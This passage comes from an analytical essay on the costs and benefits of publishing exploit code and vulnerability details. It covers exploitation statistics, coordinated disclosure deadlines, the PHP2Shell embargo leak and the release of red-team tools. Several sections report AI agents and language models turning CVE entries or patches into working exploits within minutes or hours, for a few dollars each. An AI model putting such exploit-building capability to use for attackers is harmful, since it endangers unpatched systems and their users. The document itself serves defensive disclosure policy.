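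Alternatively, attackers may have been no faster, and sensors may have detected them sooner because defenders used the published code to write detection signatures. For 17% of CVEs, sensors recorded the first attack on the day the signature went live, which suggests that attackers had already been exploiting some of those flaws undetected. But less than 0.2% of all recorded activity fell on that day. Activity spread evenly over two years would put about 0.14% on each day, so the signatures did not immediately reveal a large number of hidden attacks. Signatures also tended to arrive later when exploit code was published before the patch. Cyentia suspects that early release disrupts coordination between researchers, makers and security companies.

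The remaining explanation was that early code helps attackers. Cyentia examined this by comparing the volume of activity, rather than its timing, for exploited flaws with and without public code. Those with code had nearly 15 times as much activity, across six times as many organisations. Some flaws need no code to exploit, which inflates the activity in the group without it, so Cyentia repeated the comparison using only remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine from a distance. The ratio of activity rose to nearly 30.

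Cyentia concluded that publishing code before a patch, and perhaps publishing it at all, helps attackers more than defenders. It also wrote that it had ruled out all other hypotheses for the 98-day shift, but it had tested only the two it had thought of. In volume 6, Cyentia had promised to account for possible confounding factors (other causes that could produce the same pattern), but in volume 7 it did so only in the comparison limited to remote code execution.

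Imprecise labels in volume 7 make the results harder to follow. The curves compare flaws whose exploit code was published before the patch with flaws whose code was published after it, but the captions on several charts, and on the table of repair times, describe flaws "exploited before vs. after patch release". Read literally, the caption on the 98-day chart would make the finding circular, because flaws that attackers exploit before the patch are by definition attacked early.

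### Exploitation with and without public code

Volume 7 also contains the figures for a simpler comparison, which Cyentia did not make. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the 59,695 CVEs, sensors or analysts found exploitation of 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. The table below shows the counts calculated from those percentages.

| | Exploitation seen | None seen | Total | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
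| Public exploit code | 776 | 3,104 | 3,880 | 20.0% |
| No public code found | 1,433 | 54,382 | 55,815 | 2.6% |
| All CVEs | 2,209 | 57,486 | 59,695 | 3.7% |

Attackers exploited about one in five flaws with published exploit code and about one in 39 without it, a ratio of 7.8. Because Cyentia rounded its percentages, the true ratio could be from about 7.1 to 8.5.

The link also appears in earlier data. Volume 7 reprints the figures from the first report in the series, which covered 94,077 CVEs published from 1999 to 2017. Of these, 22.4% had exploit code, 1.8% had known exploitation and 1.2% had both. That means 5.4% of the CVEs with exploit code had known exploitation, compared with 0.8% of those without. Both rates are far lower than in the later data, partly because the older study had fewer ways of detecting attacks, but the ratio is again about 7.

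If published code were the sole cause of the difference in exploitation rates, withholding all of it would have reduced the total number of exploited flaws by 31%. Attackers would have exploited the 3,880 flaws with code at the 2.6% rate for flaws without it, or about 100 flaws instead of 776.

Only a third of exploited flaws had public code, but with 15 times the activity per flaw, they would account for roughly nine-tenths of all recorded activity. The 15-fold difference is an average, though, and a few flaws can dominate it. In volume 6, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks on the typical exploited flaw, while one in three detected attacks on the most widespread. A handful of widely attacked flaws could therefore produce much of the difference.

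### Other explanations for the link

A ratio of 7.8 does not mean that publishing code makes exploitation 7.8 times as likely, because some flaws attract both researchers and criminals. These flaws are easy to exploit over the internet, give complete control of a machine, and affect a product with millions of users. Researchers write exploits for them because the results are important, and criminals attack them for profit. Published code and attacks would therefore be correlated even if no criminal read the code.

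Epidemiologists have a way of asking how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, is computed from the observed ratio R:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For R = 7.8, that is 7.8 + √(7.8 × 6.8), or about 15. To explain the whole association, a hidden trait would have to be about 15 times as common among flaws with public code as among flaws without it, and also make exploitation about 15 times as likely. If one of these ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher. For example, a trait that made exploitation 30 times as likely would need to be only about ten times as common among flaws with code.

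A confounder that strong would be rare in medicine, but software flaws differ from one another much more than patients do, and "attractive" covers several traits. Four independent traits that each double the chance of exploitation would together multiply it by 16. Exploitation also varies considerably by product. In volume 7, attackers exploited 3.7% of all CVEs but between 10% and 20% of those in several widely used products, and a still larger share of Adobe's. The other half of the requirement also has some support. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that people are much more likely to publish exploits for some types of flaw than for others, although a flaw's severity score affected the likelihood only slightly.

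A hidden cause could explain part of the link between published code and exploitation. A trait that was five times as common among flaws with code, and made exploitation five times as likely, could bring the ratio down from 7.8 to 2.8. Cyentia's comparison limited to remote code execution flaws, which are highly desirable to attackers, is evidence against desirability as the hidden cause, because the difference in activity grew. That comparison did not control for the product's popularity or how easy each flaw was to exploit.

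The order of events also matters, because published code sometimes follows attacks, as when a researcher captures an exploit that criminals are already using and publishes an analysis of it. Volume 6 reports that the code came before the attacks for 70% of exploited CVEs. That must mean 70% of those with public code, because the four most common sequences of events in the same report, which cover 40% of the flaws, include no published code.

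If code appeared after exploitation began for the other 30%, and the same share applies to the flaws in volume 7, about 233 of the 776 belong in the row without code, because attackers first exploited them without it. The shares then become 14.9% and 3.0%, the ratio falls to 5.0, and the E-value falls to 9.5.

Published code also makes attacks easier to detect. Security companies can turn it into signatures that match attacks copying the code, while privately built attacks may go unnoticed. Cyentia's tests are evidence against a large effect of this kind on timing, but they don't establish how many attacks on flaws without public code the sensors missed altogether. If, for illustration, sensors were twice as likely to detect exploitation when code was public, this and the correction for order would together reduce the ratio to about 2.5. A hidden trait with a strength of 4.4 on each side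 would then be enough to explain the rest.

The E-value of 15 is therefore less reassuring than it appears, because it assumes that the counts are otherwise sound. Published code probably increases exploitation, given the size of the association and the direct evidence, described below, that criminals copy it. But the data can't support a sevenfold effect, and the true figure could be much smaller.

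### Why attackers ignore most published code

Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 CVEs over six years and found that about 4.1% acquired public exploit code within a year. In the table above, about 80% of the flaws with public exploit code showed no sign of exploitation.

One explanation is that attackers would rather not do the work. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, treat each new exploit as an investment with a fixed cost. An attacker who already has one that works will keep using it until a replacement is worth the effort. In their model the waiting time is:

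T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − δ/(λ + δ) × M]

C is the cost of building and deploying the new exploit, r is the revenue from each compromised machine, and M is the number of extra machines the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which patches and security software protect vulnerable machines, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait gets longer as C rises and shorter as r or M rises.

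They tested the model on records of attacks against more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. When attackers hit the same software on the same machine twice, the second attack was more likely to reuse the first flaw than to use a new one, unless the attacks were more than two years apart. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the second attacks used the same exploit. Attackers also preferred flaws that were simple to exploit and usually used only one flaw per version of a program. The exception was Internet Explorer, where attackers could make a second exploit by copying most of the code from the first.

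The model explains how published code can bring new attacks forward even though most of it goes unused. Published code lowers C, which should lead attackers to launch new attacks sooner. But if the old exploit still earns money, even free code may not be worth adapting, testing and deploying. This argument applies to attackers who already have a working exploit. Novices don't have one and may be unable to build one at all, so public code could matter much more to them.

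Allodi and colleagues did not test the effect of publication directly. They estimated attackers' effort from an official grade of how complex each flaw is to exploit, and their regressions explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. They also cite Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), who found that early disclosure had no effect on the volume of attacks and only some correlation with how soon exploits arrived. This seems to conflict with Cyentia's result, but Mitra and Ransbotham studied the disclosure of flaws, which may or may not include working code, so both findings could be right.

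An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Allodi and Massacci's *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), compared several warning signs with records of real attacks. A high severity score was no better a guide to which flaws were attacked than picking at random. A proof of concept was a significantly better guide, and an exploit on the criminal market was the best.

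That ranking fits the work-averse model, because a seller on the criminal market has already done the work of making the exploit usable and believes customers will want it. A proof of concept leaves much of that work to the reader. But the study measured prediction, not causation, and criminals may stock exploits for the flaws they would have attacked anyway.

### Criminal reuse and the benefit to defenders

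The most direct evidence of copying comes from crime packs, collections of exploits that criminals use to infect website visitors' computers. In 2013 Dan Guido, head of the security company Trail of Bits, traced the origin of 18 exploits in the 20 leading packs. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports that the crucial code in all 18 came from a researcher's release, a security company's blog post about the exploit, or a sophisticated espionage attack.

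The pack makers got some of what they needed from write-ups meant to explain attacks to defenders. For example, the only exploit in the set that worked on every version of Windows at its release had become public through an analysis of the espionage malware Duqu.

Guido's findings also bear on the baseline, p₀. He judged most of the packs' exploits unreliable and badly written, and thought their makers got good ones only when sophisticated espionage groups in effect handed them over. If that is right, many of these criminals could not have built the better exploits themselves, and the published material gave them real uplift. The espionage groups built everything in-house and gained little from publication. But Guido studied only exploits that criminals had used, not published ones they ignored, so his sample shows where the packs got their code but not how often publication leads to crime.

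Still, the article argues that defenders gain on balance from publication. Guido was more guarded. He saw defensive value in understanding how exploits work and what their limits are, but warned that code for popular targets such as Java would go straight into the packs. Other people quoted in the article made a stronger case. Darren Meyer of the security company Veracode argued that different people often discover the same flaw independently, so silence may only give a criminal more time to use it. Brian Gorenc of HP pointed out that criminals who copy public exploits are predictable and therefore easier to defend against.

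These are reasons to expect a large D, the harm that defenders avert, though nobody in the article measured it. If Gorenc is right, a copied exploit is less useful to an attacker than an original one because defenders will recognise it, but only where they have installed the signature or the patch.

*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that defenders could use to automatically convert public proofs of concept into rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. The researchers evaluated it on 45 CVEs, 37 of which had a rule in one of three widely used public collections. For 33 of those 37, a Python proof of concept was available before the first rule, by a median of 22 days.

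Defenders thus could have used the code to write a rule during those three weeks, but mostly didn't, at least in public. Meanwhile, attackers could use the code without that rule in their way. How much publication helps defenders depends heavily on how quickly somebody writes the rule, and automation could make that much faster.

### Exploitation rates in 2025 and 2026

The number of known flaws has since grown greatly, mainly because researchers now use AI to search for them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, about twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck estimated that the share attackers exploit remained at about 1.4%.

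VulnCheck calculates that percentage by dividing the number of flaws it newly listed as exploited during a period by the number of CVEs published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The result is not the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw, because many of the 495 flaws it listed in the first half of 2026 were older, and attackers may yet exploit many of the new ones. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen since then because the number of CVEs grew faster than the number of exploited flaws.

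Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation, deliberately does not divide the count of exploited flaws by the count of published flaws. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which adds to the count of published flaws without giving attackers anything new to exploit.

Absolute numbers avoid that problem. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in the two previous years. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's researchers, who use a narrower count, recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. By either count, exploitation does not appear to have grown as fast as the catalogue of flaws.

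Figures on public exploit code have become harder to compare because organisations disagree about what to count. Tenable's *Why Early Visibility Matters* found that 2.6% of 63,862 CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025 had a public proof of concept and 0.5% had been exploited. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found exploits on GitHub for about 2.5% of all CVEs ever issued. CIO Dive reported far higher figures from VulnCheck, which tracked more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,500 CVEs in 2025. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* counts 422 exploited flaws that year out of more than 40,000.

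| Source | CVEs covered | With exploit code | Exploited | Exploited share of those with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia, volume 7 | 2017–2020 | 6.5% | 3.7% | 20% |
| Tenable | January 2024 to September 2025 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 19% at most |
| VulnCheck | 2025 | About a quarter | About 1% | 4% at most |

The upper limits in the last column are certainly too high, because they assume that every exploited flaw had public code. Condon (2026) notes in *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* that a third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Attackers had also used more than half of the ransomware flaws before anybody else knew about them, so withholding code would have made no difference to those attacks.

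The fall from 20% to 4% doesn't mean that exploit code has become less useful to attackers. VulnCheck counted only flaws that were exploited by the end of the year in which they were published, whereas some of Cyentia's flaws had been public for years. Much of what now passes for exploit code also doesn't work. VulnCheck's staff check each supposed exploit that appears on GitHub, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accepted only about 45% of them in 2026, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. The most common reason for rejection was that the repository contained no exploit, and the next was that an AI model had written something that only looked like one. Repeating the two-by-two comparison today without removing such material would put thousands of worthless files in the row for public code, and would make publishing working exploits look safer than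 it is.

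## Delays and omitted details: how long they hold attackers back

Authors who present an attack write-up as defensive often wait for a fix before publishing and leave out the working code. Both steps affect attackers directly, and how much they achieve depends on whether attackers take longer to find, obtain or rebuild what is missing than defenders take to install the fix.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

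In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first reports a flaw privately to the product's maker, usually with a proof of concept. The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which versions it affects and writes a fix. If other organisations distribute the product, the maker gives them the fix early under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date. On that date the maker releases the fix with an advisory and a CVE number, and the distributors release their own updates. The researcher may publish a fuller account then or some weeks later.

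A deadline keeps the maker from putting off a fix indefinitely. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, popularised a 90-day limit, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, Project Zero publishes the technical details after 90 days if there is still no fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits until 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the maker gets seven days instead of 90. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces the affected product and the deadline's expiry date about a week after reporting a flaw.

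The 90-day delay is meant to keep attackers unaware of the flaw while the maker works on a fix. Once the fix is released, attackers can study it, so for the next 30 days the team is withholding only its own explanation and code.

### Studies of disclosure routes

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that became public at once (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws that were reported to the maker first (limited disclosure). Their data were alerts from intrusion sensors on the networks of a security company's clients. Full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks, but it raised the risk of an early first attack, made attacks spread faster and exposed a larger share of the clients to them.

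Earlier attacks can do more harm even if the number of attacks doesn't rise, because fewer systems have the fix. If limited disclosure delays attacks, it would therefore lower p₁, the attacker's chance of success with the write-up in the uplift formula, even if attackers made the same number of attempts. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because alerts record attempts rather than break-ins, and the flaws that researchers published immediately may already have been more attractive to attackers.

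Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many flaws became public. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on these periods, when defenders have too much to deal with. If that still holds, waiting for a fix could matter more now than when they collected their data, because so many more flaws become public.

Disclosing a flaw makes software makers patch it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate the chance that a maker releases a patch at a given moment, if it hasn't already. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If a secret flaw has a 1% chance of being patched on any given day, the average wait is 100 days. Disclosure would cut that to about 40 days, but attackers would know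 about the flaw throughout that time.

A deadline is meant to get some of that speed without the exposure, since the maker knows that publication is coming while the details are still secret. The study measured actual disclosure, so it doesn't establish how well the threat alone works. It also doesn't support publishing exploit code early. Cyentia later found that early code does little to speed up patches, which is compatible with the study's result because a maker whose flaw is already public has plenty of reason to hurry.

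### Why a patch is itself an attack write-up

A patch changes the flawed code, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was and often work out what it let an attacker do. This is easy with open-source software and takes more skill when only the compiled program is available. The advisory also lists the affected versions and usually the type of flaw. A publisher can't leave this information out, because administrators need the patch to protect their systems and the advisory to know they should install it.

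Turning a patch into an exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks, which gave some protection to administrators who were slow to install patches. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could do some of the work. Their system compared vulnerable programs with the patched versions and generated exploits for five Microsoft programs. They acknowledged that it wouldn't work in every case, but warned that sending out patches gradually, as Microsoft did, could let the first recipients attack people who were still waiting.

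Language models were later able to exploit flaws using a short description. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4, then a leading model, on 15 publicly known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description and one (7%) when it didn't. Nearly all of the agent's success therefore depended on text that even a cautious publisher would release. The sample was very small, and models have improved so much since then that neither figure describes what attackers can do now.

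In a larger test, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that starts from a CVE entry, gathers the public information about the flaw, and tries to recreate the vulnerable software and a working exploit. It succeeded for 428 of 841 flaws published in 2024 and 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. For flaws like those 428, a well-equipped attacker can replace the code left out of a write-up for a few dollars. For the others, leaving it out may still have hindered attackers, at least those who relied on a similar system. The exploits ran only in test environments, so an attacker would still have had to find a target and get past its other defences.

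The best-known figure from 2026 is much weaker evidence. In May, Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, described building a working exploit in 30 minutes, with a language model's help, from the published changes in several security patches for React, a widely used web framework. According to The Decoder, such work used to take experienced people days. But this is one exploit, built by an expert with more than a decade of experience, and nobody timed him doing the same job without the model. It shows that 30 minutes is possible but provides little evidence about the typical flaw or the typical attacker.

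### When other people find the same flaw

Anand's other examples concern the period before a fix, when secrecy is supposed to protect everybody. In April 2026 he reported a flaw in an online shop that let customers buy things without paying. The company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others found it and said nothing. The flaw may have been unusually easy to notice, but eleven reports show that a finder can't normally assume nobody else knows.

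A Linux kernel flaw called Dirty Frag was a more serious case. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but other people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. The embargo failed even though Kim kept to it, because an embargo binds only the people who agree to it.

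Independent discovery reduces a write-up's uplift by raising p₀, the chance of success without the write-up. When many people are running similar AI tools over the same code, a researcher who waits 90 days to publish holds attackers back for less than 90 days. Anand therefore wants researchers to push for shorter deadlines and makers to start on a fix as soon as a critical report arrives.

### Ten weeks of secrecy over PHP

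PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 the project released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider take control of a web server. The preparations were among the most extensive in any coordinated disclosure, and several participants have described how the flaws were kept secret and how that secrecy failed.

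According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working through the results of a security audit noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The security team suspected that it might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it. Every possible fix had drawbacks, the team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024, but the foundation says the team developed several fixes and couldn't choose between them. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

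On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, a cloud security company, and OpenAI later reported further ways to attack. Volker Dusch, who worked with the PHP security team on the fixes, described the first meeting with Calif in an interview (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Calif had a minimal exploit running in a test environment, and once the team saw it, everybody agreed the problem was real and the fix became the top priority.

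People who favour publishing exploits often argue that software makers don't take a flaw seriously until they see a working exploit. The PHP case supports the claim that a working exploit helps persuade them, but Calif only had to show it to the people who could fix the flaw.

The release came 71 days after Calif's report, within the 90-day norm. The PHP project publishes source code, which most users receive through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributors, so those distributors had to prepare updates too. The team also helped adapt the fix for old versions that it no longer supports. Companies such as Cloudflare prepared firewall rules before release day to protect sites that would be slow to patch. These preparations probably helped defenders more than silence alone would have, but they would have been much harder without the silence.

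They also increased the number of people who knew. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were involved. If each of 100 organisations independently had, say, a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

### How the secret came out

Five days before the release, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a software distributor, that something was coming in PHP. According to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, Chainguard independently found the same problem that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). The company received the full details only the next day.

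If Lorenc is right, the product's name was almost all that a capable team needed. Bostrom calls a pointer that shortens the search in this way an attention hazard. Lorenc later cited how easy it was in defence of publishing early, so he had a reason to stress it. Even so, the episode raises doubts about naming an affected product before a fix exists, as Project Zero does in its trial. Doing so may add little if researchers are already examining the product closely, but it could draw attackers to a neglected one.

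Accounts differ by a day on how early the public leak came because the release date moved. The release was originally planned for 22 October. The two CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, which the PHP Foundation counts as two days early. The team then brought the release forward to 21 October, so *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) puts the leak one day before the scheduled disclosure. Lorenc recalls that news started to leak on the 19th.

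Some of the leaks were accidents. Calif mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets, Greig reports. It deleted the video, but copies continued to circulate, and the foundation believes they sped up other people's work on exploits. The Tom's Hardware headline *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* refers to a user who hadn't known about any restrictions. The foundation could not simply release the fix when the rumours began, because distributors were still packaging it.

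Chainguard deliberately published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time of 14:00. Lorenc says that other security companies had confirmed exploits in the wild and that disclosure guidelines permit early release in that case. Adermann replied that people had only been probing and trying to exploit the flaws, and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Lorenc also says he notified the disclosure group immediately, while Adermann says there was no communication with the PHP team. Both could be true if the message went to the group but not to the PHP team.

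Barnes sides with the foundation and argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could survive, since somebody is always probing. That is a good objection to the rule Lorenc applied, but it is harder to establish how much damage the early release did. Chainguard made the fixed versions available to everyone, not just its customers, so some users were protected six hours early, but attackers could study the fix during that time while most administrators had nothing to install. The foundation had identified no functional exploit by the official release, which suggests that the early versions gave attackers little they could use in those hours, although they may have given somebody a head start.

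### Attempts and break-ins after the release

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches and before the flaws were public. Either someone outside the group had heard about the flaws, or someone had found them independently.

Attack attempts rose sharply after the release. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, gives Cloudflare's figures: thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the following morning. Chainguard's early release came in the ten hours before the announcement, but the leaked video and the rumours were also having an effect then, so we can't tell from the figures which of them attracted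 the attackers.

Almost none of this worked at first. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack by 22 October, and the vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected. But capable teams could exploit them. Matt Suiche, a researcher at the security startup Tolmo, said his team had built an exploit in less than a day. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's account of its discovery, describes using AI models to develop exploits and adapt them to several applications in hours. Wiz already knew the flaws thoroughly, so its figure doesn't show how fast an outsider could work from the patch.

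Reports over the next week seemed to contradict each other, mostly because they were based on different measurements. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the position on 26 October. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation attempts from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi of Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoy machines he had configured to make success easy. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, had withdrawn a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. On 27 October Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's follow-up, reported a limited number of attempts and no successes in the company's own data.

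The first substantial evidence of harm came two days later. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security company Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls, most of which the intruder had attacked on 23 and 24 October. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful exploitations. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) gives Dream's total as 25 but includes management servers as well as firewalls, which may explain the difference. Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls.

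Dream suspects that a Chinese group using AI tools was responsible. The intruder narrowed about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet to 240 targets and broke into 24 of them. On 22, the intruder only installed a means of returning later. The attack went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The exploit wasn't public, and Dream concluded that the group had apparently developed it independently and tailored it to that type of firewall.

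In this case, a skilled group had a working exploit within about three days of the release, although nobody had published one. Less skilled attackers depended on code they could copy. Shriki and colleagues saw attackers using public code, but it failed in every attempt they recorded. After six days, they still knew of no public exploit that worked from start to finish against an arbitrary target. Wiz had shown its own exploits only in videos. Trail of Bits, another security firm, also had a working exploit that it hadn't released, which its chief executive described as "production-grade". If either firm had published its code, the attackers who failed could have tried something much better.

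It is unclear from PHP2Shell how much of the difference was due to withholding. The flaws were also difficult to exploit, firewall rules blocked some attempts, and many organisations took their websites offline. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of break-ins could mean that the danger had been exaggerated or that the preparations had worked.

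Defenders fared worse with React2Shell, a critical flaw in React that became public with its fix on 3 December 2025. Amazon reported that groups linked to China tried to exploit it within hours of disclosure. It was much easier to exploit reliably, so attackers had less to rebuild.

### Rebuilding time against repair time

What an omission is worth depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems in the meantime. Suppose the number of vulnerable systems halves every H days after a fix, and attackers who have an exploit break into the remaining ones at a constant rate. If leaving out the code delays those attackers by r days, the share of their break-ins that it prevents is:

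1 − 2^(−r/H)

Two measurements show how much repair speed can vary. Shriki and colleagues found that the number of internet-exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% over six days after disclosure, which corresponds to a half-life of roughly four days. Cyentia's older data, covering all kinds of flaws, suggest that organisations take about 97 days to fix half of all instances.

| Delay before attackers have working code | Break-ins prevented, half-life of 4 days | Break-ins prevented, half-life of 97 days |
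|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 day | 16% | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 70% | 5% |
| 30 days | 99% | 19% |

A week's delay helps defenders a great deal in an emergency, when everybody is patching, but it helps little with an ordinary flaw that administrators won't patch for months. An hour's delay helps very little in either case. If Anand's 30 minutes became typical of attackers, leaving out the code would no longer do much good.

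For novices, the delay ends as soon as one competent person rebuilds the code and posts it, and AI has increased the number of people who can do that.

The formula overstates the benefit of omitting details in one respect, because some systems never receive a fix. Greig cites an estimate by the security company Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may not get the patch. He also cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, with at least 758,000 showing versions that were no longer supported. An attacker delayed by a month will still find those machines. If repairs begin quickly and then level off, the first week's delay would be less valuable than the table suggests.

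### Whether to withhold proofs of concept now

The case for withholding working exploit code is strongest when a flaw is hard to exploit and the fix is spreading fast, as with PHP2Shell. Rebuilding the code takes even experts time, and patching removes a large share of the targets each day. Defenders also lose less than publishers sometimes claim, because the exploit can still be shared privately with the software's maker and with companies that write firewall rules. This is how Cloudflare and others had protection ready on release day.

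That arrangement leaves out everyone who isn't in the group. Without a working exploit, an administrator may find it hard to test whether a particular server is vulnerable or whether a workaround works, and independent researchers can't use the code to write detection signatures. Other material circulates instead, and much of it is worthless. Dusch said that several of the exploit demonstrations he checked on social media worked only against a specially modified version of PHP. A publisher can partly meet this need by releasing a harmless test for the vulnerability, although the test may also help an attacker work out the omitted details.

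A better argument against withholding details is that they are becoming cheaper to reconstruct. When an AI system can do this for a few dollars, omission mainly inconveniences defenders who lack the time or tools to do the same, while organised attackers carry on. The Dream case fits this argument, since the group evidently didn't need anyone else's code. But very few attackers can do what that group did, which was to tailor an exploit to one type of firewall and also use a second flaw. The case is therefore a weak reason to publish details that would help less capable attackers.

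A sensible publisher would therefore decide flaw by flaw whether to withhold the exploit. If a competent outsider with a current AI model can rebuild it from the patch in an afternoon, there is little point in withholding it for a month. If several good teams have tried to rebuild it and failed, withholding it while people patch is probably worth the inconvenience. Before release, the publisher can test how hard the exploit is to rebuild by giving a colleague only the patch and timing the attempt.

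Waiting for the fix is still worthwhile in most cases, because releasing details earlier leaves defenders with nothing to install. But waiting makes sense only if someone is working on the fix, and makers now receive reports faster than they can deal with them. The PHP security team had published 15 CVEs since the start of July and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In November 2026 VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although many of the reports may have been recent and some fixes may not have been recorded.

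Deadlines work badly under these conditions. Arora and Krishnan found that software makers patch sooner once a flaw is public, but a volunteer with 50 urgent reports can fix one sooner only by delaying the others. If researchers publish on day 90 regardless, attackers get details of flaws that have no fix. If researchers keep extending the deadline, someone else may find the same flaws by running a similar AI tool over the code. Researchers can shorten the wait and avoid choosing between these risks by sending a tested patch with the report, provided the maintainers have time to review it.

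## Attack tools released for testing defences

A researcher can hold back an exploit until most people have installed the fix, but people who make software for testing defences can't, because red teams need a working attack all year round.

These tools perform functions that criminals also need. Many are for use after a break-in. A small program on the captured machine reports to a control server, which the operator uses to send it instructions, such as to copy files or move to another machine. Other tools are libraries, pieces of code that each carry out one technique and can be built into a larger program.

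To find out how well a defence works against an attack, a tester has to carry one out, and the tool for doing so will also work for someone who has no permission. Antivirus makers have long agreed on a harmless test, a short, inert file that their products treat as a virus so that customers can check that the software is switched on. The file is no use to an attacker, but a product that catches it may still miss every real attack.

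Many developers market their attack tools to red teams, but other people use them too. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future judges in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) that most of the testing tools it tracks have had both legitimate and malicious users.

### What attackers took from open-source tools

Security specialists had argued for more than a decade, mostly from personal experience, about whether to publish such tools. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to supply data. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, writes that one side thinks free tools arm attackers and save them development costs. The other side values the tools for educating defenders, equipping testers and bringing new people into an industry short of staff.

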